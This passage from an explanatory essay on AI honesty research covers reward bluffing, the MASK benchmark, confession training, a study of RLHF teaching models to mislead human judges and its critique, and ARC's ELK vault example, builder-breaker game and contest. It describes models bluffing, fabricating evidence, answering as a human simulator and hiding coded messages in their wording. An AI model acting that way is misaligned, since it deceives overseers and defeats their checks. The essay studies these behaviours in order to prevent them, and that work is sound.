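which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and does better to abstain, whereas under right-or-wrong marking it would expect 0.8 and answer.

The penalty works only if the marker can recognise a wrong answer, and training methods that use this idea have the same requirement. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes TruthRL, which gives separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, and relies on another model to judge which answers are correct.

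*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a program can check only one of two possible answers. In one task, a small model judges whether a piece of code is faulty or correct. If it answers "faulty", it must give an input that makes the code fail, which a program can test. If it answers "correct", it gets the reward without a check, because tests can't prove that code is correct. The model is therefore always rewarded for calling faulty code correct.

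Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a working counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On faulty code, the model earns pr on average if it honestly offers a counterexample and b if it bluffs by answering "correct", so it should stay honest if pr/b is greater than 1. One of the code models had a p of 0.735, so the reward for a counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere.

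Checking also helped just below the threshold. On the logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that initially gave honest answers the same average reward, regardless of whether they were valid. Honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with the checker, but collapsed in all four with the lottery. The checker rewarded valid attempts, so the model got better at them and honesty became worthwhile. But when the reward was too generous, with pr/b at 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

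In one logic-puzzle setting, the model still represented the truth internally after training had caused its honesty to collapse. A simple detector of its internal activity, fitted before this training, could still be used to identify the right answer. But an overseer who could not check any counterexamples would not know p, and so could not tell which rewards would keep the model honest.

### Training for honesty instead of accuracy

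If a model has information that it does not report, rewarding honesty may be more useful than rewarding accuracy. Researchers have often confused honesty with accuracy. Ren and colleagues recount in the MASK paper that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, the misconceptions benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, because they repeated misconceptions more often. The trend then reversed with even larger models. Neither change shows whether the models were saying what they believed.

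The MASK benchmark does test this, by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own belief. To establish the belief, the researchers asked the model a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no matters, they also asked two indirect questions to check whether the answers were consistent. Evasive answers do not count as lies. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

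Researchers don't need to know the right answer to calculate the honesty score, so they could in principle calculate it for a question that nobody can answer. But the score assumes that a model is sincere when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that always answers as a human observer would, called a human simulator, could give the same false answer to the neutral question and under pressure, and the score would not count that answer as a lie.

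Ren and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on older Llama-2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised honesty by 12.2 percentage points in the smaller model and 8.8 in the larger one. Changing the models' internal representations raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. In a separate test, they removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asked it whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

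OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to make such admissions. On request, the model follows its answer with a "confession", a report on whether it obeyed its instructions. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences with the required numbers whether or not they were right, then admitted in the confession that it had not complied.

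In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a third of them, it would have failed to confess to about 13% of its misbehaviour.

In another experiment, OpenAI had a weaker model judge both the answers and the confessions. Over the course of the experiment, the weak judge rated the main answers higher while a stronger judge rated them lower, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge.

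This is some of the best evidence that honesty training can work with a judge the model can fool. But the experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake, which more honesty would not fix. A much more capable model might also be able to invent a consistent story easily.

### When the checker is a person in a hurry

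RLHF relies on people's approval, which can diverge from correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on two tasks with known answers. In one, a Llama-2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

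For the reading task, the researchers trained the model using a reward model that imitated human judgements, either of arguments on this task or of chatbot answers in general. For the programming task, they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with a three-minute limit, and ten students to judge the programs, with a ten-minute limit. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which answers came from the trained model.

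| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read. One of them passed every test its judge devised but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program, which the judge had recognized as wrong, passed 58.3%.

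Every judge worked under a time limit, so the experiment does not show how much the limit contributed to the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the judges' tendency to approve wrong answers grew much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm. They also tested a detector based on a model's internal activity, which had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code but did little better than chance on their own models.

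Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the reading experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred each. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model never saw any of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

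They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The passage therefore explains most of the gain, while the newer model or the new prompts stopped the decline. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

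Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often cannot read long sources. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but not from the model in training, which could not learn to give right answers that it had no means of finding. A superhuman model, by contrast, would know answers that its judge did not. Neither team tested that case by giving the full passage to the model and none of it to the reward model. The original numbers are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, and weaker evidence about what a knowledgeable model would do. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

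### What could work without a checker

Most of Tian's pipeline does not need anyone who knows the truth.

| Step | What it relies on | If nobody can check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model | Works as before |
| Splitting into claims | A model that can follow the text | Works only while such a model exists |
| Scoring by reference | A text that settles each claim | Fails |
| Scoring by confidence | Agreement among the model's answers | Runs, but with unknown accuracy |
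| Pairing and training | The scores | Runs, and passes on any errors in the scores |

In 2023, GPT-3.5 was used to split texts into single claims, and it was more capable than the models that wrote them. There is no more capable model to do this for the most capable model in the world. Splitting also hides some errors, because every line of a long argument may be acceptable by itself while the conclusion does not follow.

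Confidence scoring is the most likely replacement for a reference text. Suppose a model answers 19 times out of 20 that a new compound is safe, and no chemist can tell whether it is. The score is 0.95 whether the model has worked out the chemistry correctly, absorbed a mistake repeated throughout the literature, or worked out that the compound is dangerous but given the answer a chemist would expect. Confession training might expose the deception, if honesty remains easier than deception for such a model. It would not expose the mistake from the literature, because the model would sincerely believe it.

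## What does the problem of eliciting latent knowledge ask for?

Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally and does not necessarily report. For example, a model might work out that a compound is dangerous but give the answer a chemist would expect. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. A full solution would transfer to superhuman systems by definition, because it would have to work on the questions that the overseer can't check.

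### The vault

The example that runs through the report is a diamond in a high-security vault. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for a person to operate well against a skilled thief. An AI system operates it instead:

1. The system proposes a sequence of actions for the machinery.
2. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and the proposed actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
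3. Another model, trained on people's judgements of such videos, scores how good the predicted video looks.
4. After trying many sequences, the system carries out the one with the highest score.

People judge only the video, so the system can use plans that no person could have devised or even understood. But a plan also scores well if it merely makes the diamond look safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. A plan that lets this happen produces the same video as one that keeps the thief out, so both get the same score. The system might also discover this trick on its own.

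To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the photograph. If it had accounted only for the theft, it would have predicted an empty pedestal. In this sense it knows about the tampering, although its output doesn't reveal that the tampering happened.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor. People would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The researchers would rather have developers attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were reliable, people could reject any plan that got a "no" without understanding how the theft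 worked.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is crude enough that people can see what happened and label the right answers. Developers hope that the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can understand.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

This training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the matching phrase.

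It could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the predicted video and the actions. The simulator works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer.

Christiano and colleagues write both reporters as short programs for a toy world, the grid of live and dead cells in John Conway's Game of Life. The same definitions work for the vault. Let h be one possible course of events and p(h) the probability that the predictor gives it. Asked how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, the reporters answer:

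- Direct translator: the sum of p(h) over every h in which the diamond is in the vault.
- Human simulator: the sum, over every h, of p(h) × q(h), where q(h) is how likely a person would think it that the diamond is there after seeing the video that h produces.

Suppose the predictor gives a 90% probability to the photograph trick and 10% to a successful defence, and a person watching either video would be 99% sure the diamond was safe. The direct translator gives a 10% probability that the diamond is safe, while the human simulator gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 99%.

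In the easy cases used for training, a person's beliefs about what happened would be correct. Both reporters therefore match every label, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy doesn't favor any particular system among those that do perfectly in training, then it may produce a system that gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, but it means that feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty, however accurate the feedback. A guarantee would require another reason for training to produce the direct translator, perhaps one based on the model's internal computation.

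Economists know ways to get people to report private information honestly. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But ELK requires a model that answers people's questions honestly even when no reward depends on its answer.

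### When the labels contain mistakes

Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 950 right. In the other 50 cases, the thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy, and the labellers said the diamond was still there. The predictor detected every swap, and the direct translator reports them, so it matches only 950 labels. The human simulator gives the answers people would give, so it matches all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the human simulator.

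Random errors have a different effect because a reporter can't predict them from what people believe. For example, the labellers might press the wrong key 50 times for reasons unrelated to the video.

| Cause of the 50 wrong labels | Labels the direct translator matches | Labels the human simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 glass copies | 950 | 1,000 |
| 30 glass copies, 20 wrong keys | 950 | 980 |
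| 50 wrong keys | 950 | 950 |

The human simulator's lead equals the number of systematic errors in the labels, so the labels' overall accuracy can be misleading. If a labeler pressed the wrong key at random on 100 of 1,000 labels, the simulator would gain no advantage, but it would gain a small one if the other 999 labels were correct and a glass copy fooled the labeler once. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish noisy mistakes from learnable ones. In their framework, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system capable enough to do as well as possible under any conditions simulates the evaluator.

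Astral Codex Ten concludes that one wrong label is enough to rule out "tell the truth" as the rule that fits all the examples. That is correct for a perfect fit, but developers often accept a slightly worse fit in exchange for a model that is simpler or faster. Training then minimises

(share of labels missed) + λK,

where K measures the model's complexity, or some other property that developers want to discourage, and λ is how heavily they penalise it. With 50 systematic errors in 1,000, the direct translator wins if its λK is lower than the human simulator's by more than 0.05. With one such error, a difference of just over 0.001 is enough.

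This is why Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as secondary, although others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had treated them as a central obstacle. If the human simulator has the lower K, training favours it even when every label is right. If training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would also tolerate some errors, and developers could reduce those errors by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, by having an AI critic point out what the labeller might have missed, or by rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter.

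### What "worst case" means

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works however the predictor represents the world. Its concepts might closely resemble ours, or it might track atoms or use abstractions for which people have no words. A predictor that tracks atoms has no single entry for "diamond", so a direct translator must identify which arrangements of atoms count as one, and doing so could be more complicated than imitating a person. They call the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones ontology identification.

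A strategy therefore fails if someone can describe a plausible predictor for which it would produce a dishonest reporter, even if that predictor is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues tested a series of proposals this way, and none of them passed.

Not every wrong answer from a reporter counts as a counterexample. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", doesn't count because, according to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", ordinary training techniques should prevent such behaviour. The question must also be straightforward, such as whether a thief has stolen the diamond. Whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years doesn't qualify. And the model must understand the question and know that its answer is wrong. The worst case therefore concerns how the model works internally, not questions that are hard to interpret.

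"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that answers to plain questions may be enough for safety. If people can tell whether an AI system's plans would leave them alive, healthy and able to think for themselves, they can let their future selves decide harder questions about what they want.

A solution must also produce an honest model that needs only slightly more computation than the original and does its main job about as well. Otherwise, developers would be tempted to use the original, which hides information.

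### How this differs from factuality tuning

Fine-tuning for factuality and ELK both try to get true statements out of a model, but they differ on almost every practical point.

| | Factuality tuning | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| What developers train | A language model's habits in writing prose | A reporter that draws on what another part of the model has worked out |
| Who supplies the truth | A reference text, or the consistency of the model's answers | The model itself, with people labelling only the easy cases |
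| What counts as success | Fewer false claims on average | No plain question to which the model gives an answer it clearly knows is worse than another |
| What counts as failure | False claims remain as common, or useful content disappears | One plausible way for the model to work that would leave it hiding what it knows |

If a model sincerely believes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 and says so, it makes an error that factuality tuning is supposed to remove. ELK permits this error because the model has no better answer to give. The vault's human simulator, by contrast, could answer every checkable question correctly and get a perfect factuality score, yet it is what ELK is meant to prevent.

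Partial success also counts differently in factuality research and in ELK. A factuality method that removes only some of a model's false claims still helps readers. A reporter that is honest about more of the thefts, but not all of them, might help the vault's owner, but it would count as progress towards a worst-case solution only if the method behind it also brought such a solution closer. Christiano and colleagues see their counterexamples as simple obstacles to the kind of standard that *Truthful AI* proposed, and ELK as an attempt to overcome them.

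### Might the worst case never arise?

Most of the counterexamples assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram in which each fact has a probability that depends on the facts linked to it. Real neural networks are messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that a strategy should at least work in a case this simple, and that a realistic network would probably do something similar alongside other things. They don't expect messiness to make honesty easier, though it might delay a method's failure. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that failed on a tidy predictor with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) might not fail on a messy one until it had a trillion.

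Even so, training on easy questions might produce honest reporters in practice. Or weaker AI systems that people can still oversee might solve the problem for them. Christiano and colleagues say that people who are optimistic about alignment generally seem to believe one of these two things. The researchers don't rule out either, but they worry that a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI becomes able to, with little warning and no time to develop another. Theoretical work also lets them consider many strategies in the time it would take to test one, including strategies for systems that don't exist yet.

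This is a good argument for having some people prepare for the worst, but it doesn't show that a strategy that fails on paper will fail in practice. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. If real predictors mostly used human concepts, a simple strategy could work well despite a counterexample about atoms. Later experiments inspired by ELK are better evidence about what training tends to produce.

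### Is there a fact about what a model knows?

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one before the problem is solved. Instead, they look for several signs that a model knows something. The question should be about something in the world with effects that people roughly understand. The model should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation should track the fact in question and improve its predictions. All of these signs are present in the photograph example. Christiano and colleagues argue that a precise definition can wait until a strategy fails only in cases where it is debatable whether the model knew.

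Commenters on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, questioned whether the diamond example is clear. Ramana Kumar could not see how the diamond's presence could be unambiguous if no possible observation would let a person settle it. The reply was that one can imagine a toy universe in which we know exactly what causes people to believe in diamonds. We could then say whether that cause was present, even if nobody inside that universe could find out. Charlie Steiner objected that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about the world, so a powerful search for good-looking plans might find cases where human concepts stop making sense.

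The report has its own example of a concept that doesn't quite fit. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. The answer should be yes if they have flu, because people use "miasma" for whatever causes such outbreaks, and no if someone poisoned them. But Christiano and colleagues consider the human idea of miasma too vague to accept in a counterexample.

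Friedl and colleagues avoid some of this vagueness by defining honesty through the probabilities in a model's own picture of the world. But they assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They ask what it would mean for a model to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in its own picture. So their definition is clear when people and the model share concepts, but ELK may be hardest when they don't.

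### Where the problem stands in 2026

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a competition and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* took a new approach to the vault example. It looks for a way to distinguish a model's prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. The idea is to find out why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond on screen, and raise an alarm when it expects one for a different reason. This would not require a reporter that can put everything the model knows into words.

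By the summer of 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working mainly on explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's account, describes the hope of watching structure form in a model during training and using it to estimate how the model will behave. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director calls the work "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months advancing it.

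The essay *ARC's research agenda* objects that no version of mechanistic anomaly detection has a concrete algorithm. It also argues that the method would miss a model that had been deceptive throughout training, because deception would be part of the usual reason for everything it did. And some of what a model learns, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", is a bare fact with no deeper mechanism to explain. The essay says the Center avoids this difficulty by studying small networks on formal tasks, but would face it again with models trained on real data.

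Other work has returned to training methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking the deployed model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Friedl and colleagues defined the problem more precisely in 2026 but offered no solution, hoping that others would. Nobody has yet published a strategy that meets the standard set in 2021.

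## How can a method be judged by argument before it can be tested?

Christiano and colleagues rejected all their own strategies for eliciting latent knowledge without training a model. The models of 2021 were too weak for a realistic test, so the researchers played what they call a game. A builder proposes a way to train a model, and a breaker describes how it could go wrong. One person can play both parts. A round goes like this:

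1. The builder proposes a training strategy and explains why it should work.
2. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the model works internally and how people judge its answers.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder looks for a contradiction in the breaker's story and can keep asking for more detail.

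If the breaker's story holds up, the builder has to revise or replace the strategy. Otherwise, the breaker has to find another story. A strategy is accepted only as long as nobody knows of a plausible counterexample, and if none turns up as the game continues, the strategy is ready for experiments. The game can also end with a case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which would be a reason to doubt that the problem has a general solution.

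### Reasons for arguing first

Christiano argued in *My research methodology* (2021) that the method is fast, lets researchers spend much of their time on toy cases that are easy to reason about, and doesn't require them to know what future AI will look like. An experiment on a current model, by contrast, may succeed because of a feature that changes in later models.

Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. He counted a strategy as failing if it produced a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if it was too expensive to compete with ordinary training.

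The builder can sometimes show that a story about how a method fails contradicts itself. In one of Christiano's stories, a model predicts the world by simulating every atom, so it has no use for human concepts. This story contradicted itself because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. Christiano then changed the model to one that takes shortcuts but still reasons in terms foreign to people, which removed the contradiction and brought back the original difficulty.

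### Four strategies for the vault

In the opening round of the ELK game, the builder proposes training a model on easy cases that people have labelled. The breaker replies that this training could produce a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would. The builder then needs a training method that favours a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred.

One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would then disagree with the operator's labels. The breaker responds with a better imitator that checks all hundred weaknesses. It would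 match every label but miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

The builder can then have AI assistants teach people new things, so that those people can stage and label attacks no unaided person would understand. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and competent. The new counterexample is that people may need far more computation to learn what the predictor knows than the predictor did. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of its weights to improve its predictions, while people and their assistants learn through experiments and arguments they can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why they fold that way. With limited computation, even the best-informed people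 may not learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that imitates them would match every label but miss attacks that depend on what they never learned.

This rules out relying on labels alone, even with help from debate or similar oversight methods, if the solution has to work in the worst case and remain competitive in the time and computation it uses. With enough of both, people might learn everything they needed. They could also try to adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then they could label only the video itself.

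Developers could penalise complicated reporters, to favour direct translators over human simulators. A human simulator has to include a whole model of how a person understands the world, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours.

The breaker makes the predictor bigger. Suppose the human simulator always has a complexity of 100, while the translator's complexity is 30 for each level of description between everyday objects and the predictor's own concepts. If the predictor reasons about rigid bodies, one level down, the translator's complexity is 30, so the complexity penalty selects the translator. It does the same if the predictor reasons about molecules (60) or atoms (90). But if the predictor reasons about physical fields, the translator's complexity is 120, and the penalty selects the human simulator. The penalty therefore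 helps only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

Penalising the reporter for slow computation might favour the translator, because it can look up something the predictor has already computed. The simulator must work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, even to answer one question. But in a predictor with 10¹³ internal variables, looking up the diamond might mean consulting a great many of them, while imitating a person would take no more computation than before. Harder questions would help only if the translator could answer them with less computation than the simulator, and both may be unable to answer a question that requires breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more hope than the others, because they couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would take less computation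 to answer honestly.

A variation penalises reporters for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, while the simulator has to wait for the finished video in case the thief's fake screen tears and reveals the theft. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who disables the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor has computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers as soon as either result is available will finish sooner than an honest one.

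Several outsiders proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The reward is meant to favor a direct translator, which passes on real information about the vault, over a human simulator, which repeats what anyone could infer from the video. But a reporter could give the simulator's answers and still earn the reward by hiding a message to the second system in the wording.

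Better versions of this proposal stopped the reporter from choosing its own wording and required its answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then had to assume that some facts were almost unconnected to anything people could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The reporter could use arbitrary answers about those facts as a code. Developers therefore can't use helpfulness to another system as a stand-in for honesty towards people unless they can prevent every such code.

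### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited anyone to play the builder and offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample the Center had described so far. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as it forced the breaker to add a new counterexample. The full $50,000 was for an idea that the Center had not considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

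In an early round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest, the judges assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). Prizes averaged about $7,800 over the whole contest, and no entry solved the problem.

The Center gave an honourable mention to the version of the second-system proposal that allowed hidden messages in the wording, and prizes to versions that forced it to assume unconstrained facts. It sorted about 90% of all entries into families according to the counterexamples that broke them. Three more of these were:

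| Proposal | How it might expose a human simulator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The simulator answers the same way whenever the video is the same | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and makes up varied answers |
| Penalise reporters that developers could easily turn into predictors of human behaviour | The simulator contains a model of a person | A scrambled simulator, whose parts nobody can reuse |
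| Require similar answers for similar states of the world | The simulator's answer jumps when a theft becomes just too fast for the camera | A predictor that stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |

Most entries explored approaches that the Center had already considered. This could mean that the Center had covered the obvious possibilities well, but it is weaker evidence than if the entrants had started independently, because they had learned the game from the Center's report, with its examples and list of counterexamples.

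### What surviving the game would prove

One bad case is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely the case, so the method will reject some techniques that would work in practice. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that a system that would misbehave only in exotic circumstances may never meet them, or developers may retrain it before it does. Shah accepted the objection that superhuman AI would itself create exotic circumstances, but thought these might not be the ones in which the system fails, and saw no strong reason to expect either outcome.

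Christiano also responds in *My research methodology* to the objection that real networks are messier than the imagined ones. He writes that he had seen no alignment scheme that worked *because* a model was complicated. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. This is a good reply if safety requires every part of the model to be sound. It is less convincing if a developer only needs training to usually find the honest policy.

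Rejected strategies may still be useful. Christiano and colleagues expected that a best-guess method for real systems would draw on many of the ideas they had rejected, and that the counterexamples would help developers decide what to measure. For instance, if a complexity penalty fails when the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, developers have a reason to study how different they are.

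The method also depends on the players' judgement and imagination. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Shah asked how convincing a failure story has to be before the builder should abandon an algorithm. Iterated amplification, one of Christiano's earlier proposals, breaks a hard task into pieces that people can judge with help from AI assistants. Critics asked early on how it could translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one, but Christiano thought until mid-2017 that the proposal might work without too many big changes.

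Christiano told Shah that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. He said he had probably never had a version of amplification without a known way to fail, and had expected to fix the problems as he went. So the players can agree that a counterexample exists and still disagree about whether the builder needs a small revision or a new idea. They also can't be sure that the counterexamples are sound. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of ELK, Christiano acknowledged that the existing ones might have unrecognised faults.

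A strategy can survive every attempt to break it and still be flawed. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 proposals would work in every case, and that the breaker overlooks the flaw in 10% of the other 950. Then 145 proposals survive, and only 34% of them work. If the breaker overlooks just 1% of flaws, 84% of the survivors work. Nobody knows the real rate, and it probably rises as the imagined AI gets further beyond the breaker's understanding. Christiano hoped for convincing arguments, backed by years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, and then experiments that could still turn up surprises. He did not expect a proof of safety.

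Theorists have made progress from similar beginnings. Early cryptographers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only later turned them into exact definitions. But nobody can fully specify a story about the world, the way a mathematician can eventually write down every node and link in a hard case for a network algorithm. The Alignment Research Center did make one related game precise. In a paper on backdoors, summarised on the Center's site, an attacker changes how a model behaves on a secret trigger, and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it appears. Both players' moves are defined exactly, so the researchers could prove which kinds of model the defender can protect.

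### The gap between theory and practice

A strategy with no flaws in theory might still work badly when engineers try to use it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates this problem from the one the builder and breaker work on. He compares the capability of three systems. The most capable is the unaligned benchmark, which developers train purely to be as capable as possible. The second is the most capable system that known alignment strategies could produce if carried out perfectly. The third is the aligned system that developers would actually manage to build.

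Shlegeris calls the drop from the second level to the third the theory-practice gap. Part of it comes from ordinary practical problems, such as checking the quality of work by the people who provide feedback. Part may come from the structure of the AI. If the best way to build a powerful system is something like simulated evolution, developers might have no good place to insert human oversight. Some necessary questions may also be too hard to compute. Determining whether any input would make a model misbehave, for example, could be like factoring a 2,048-bit number.

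The drop from the first level to the second is a different problem. Known strategies mostly restrict a system to reasoning that people can follow, perhaps with help, and Shlegeris thinks this excludes some of the most powerful ways of reasoning. Systems might keep behaving well where people can no longer evaluate them, which would raise the second level, but that depends on facts about neural networks that argument alone can't settle. Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that someone would find a scheme that clearly solved most of these problems before human-level AI. Shah gave perhaps a 20% chance if the scheme could not rely on such facts.

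A researcher's view of the two drops largely determines whether they think builder–breaker work is worthwhile. If good behaviour generalises easily, the first drop is small and most of the remaining work is engineering. If it doesn't, even perfect engineering would produce a system that is either much weaker than its competitors or unsafe.

Christiano's essay accepts much of the practical concern. He expected applied work to take orders of magnitude more resources than theory, even if theorists found a very good algorithm. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work mattered, so he wanted both kinds of work done at the same time. His case for theory is that engineers can't eliminate the first drop by carrying out an inadequate strategy more carefully.

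### From counterexamples to formal explanations

The game kept producing pairs of reporters that gave the same answers in training for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center said in its contest rules that it suspected better data would never be enough and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure. In much of its later work, the center has tried to give computers a way to explain that structure.

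It began with heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a reason why they are related. The Alignment Research Center described *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, its 2022 paper on the subject, as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how such an argument could help. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three separate things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million, and that the model's structure shows them to be independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

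10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model on random inputs to see this happen once, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs in total.

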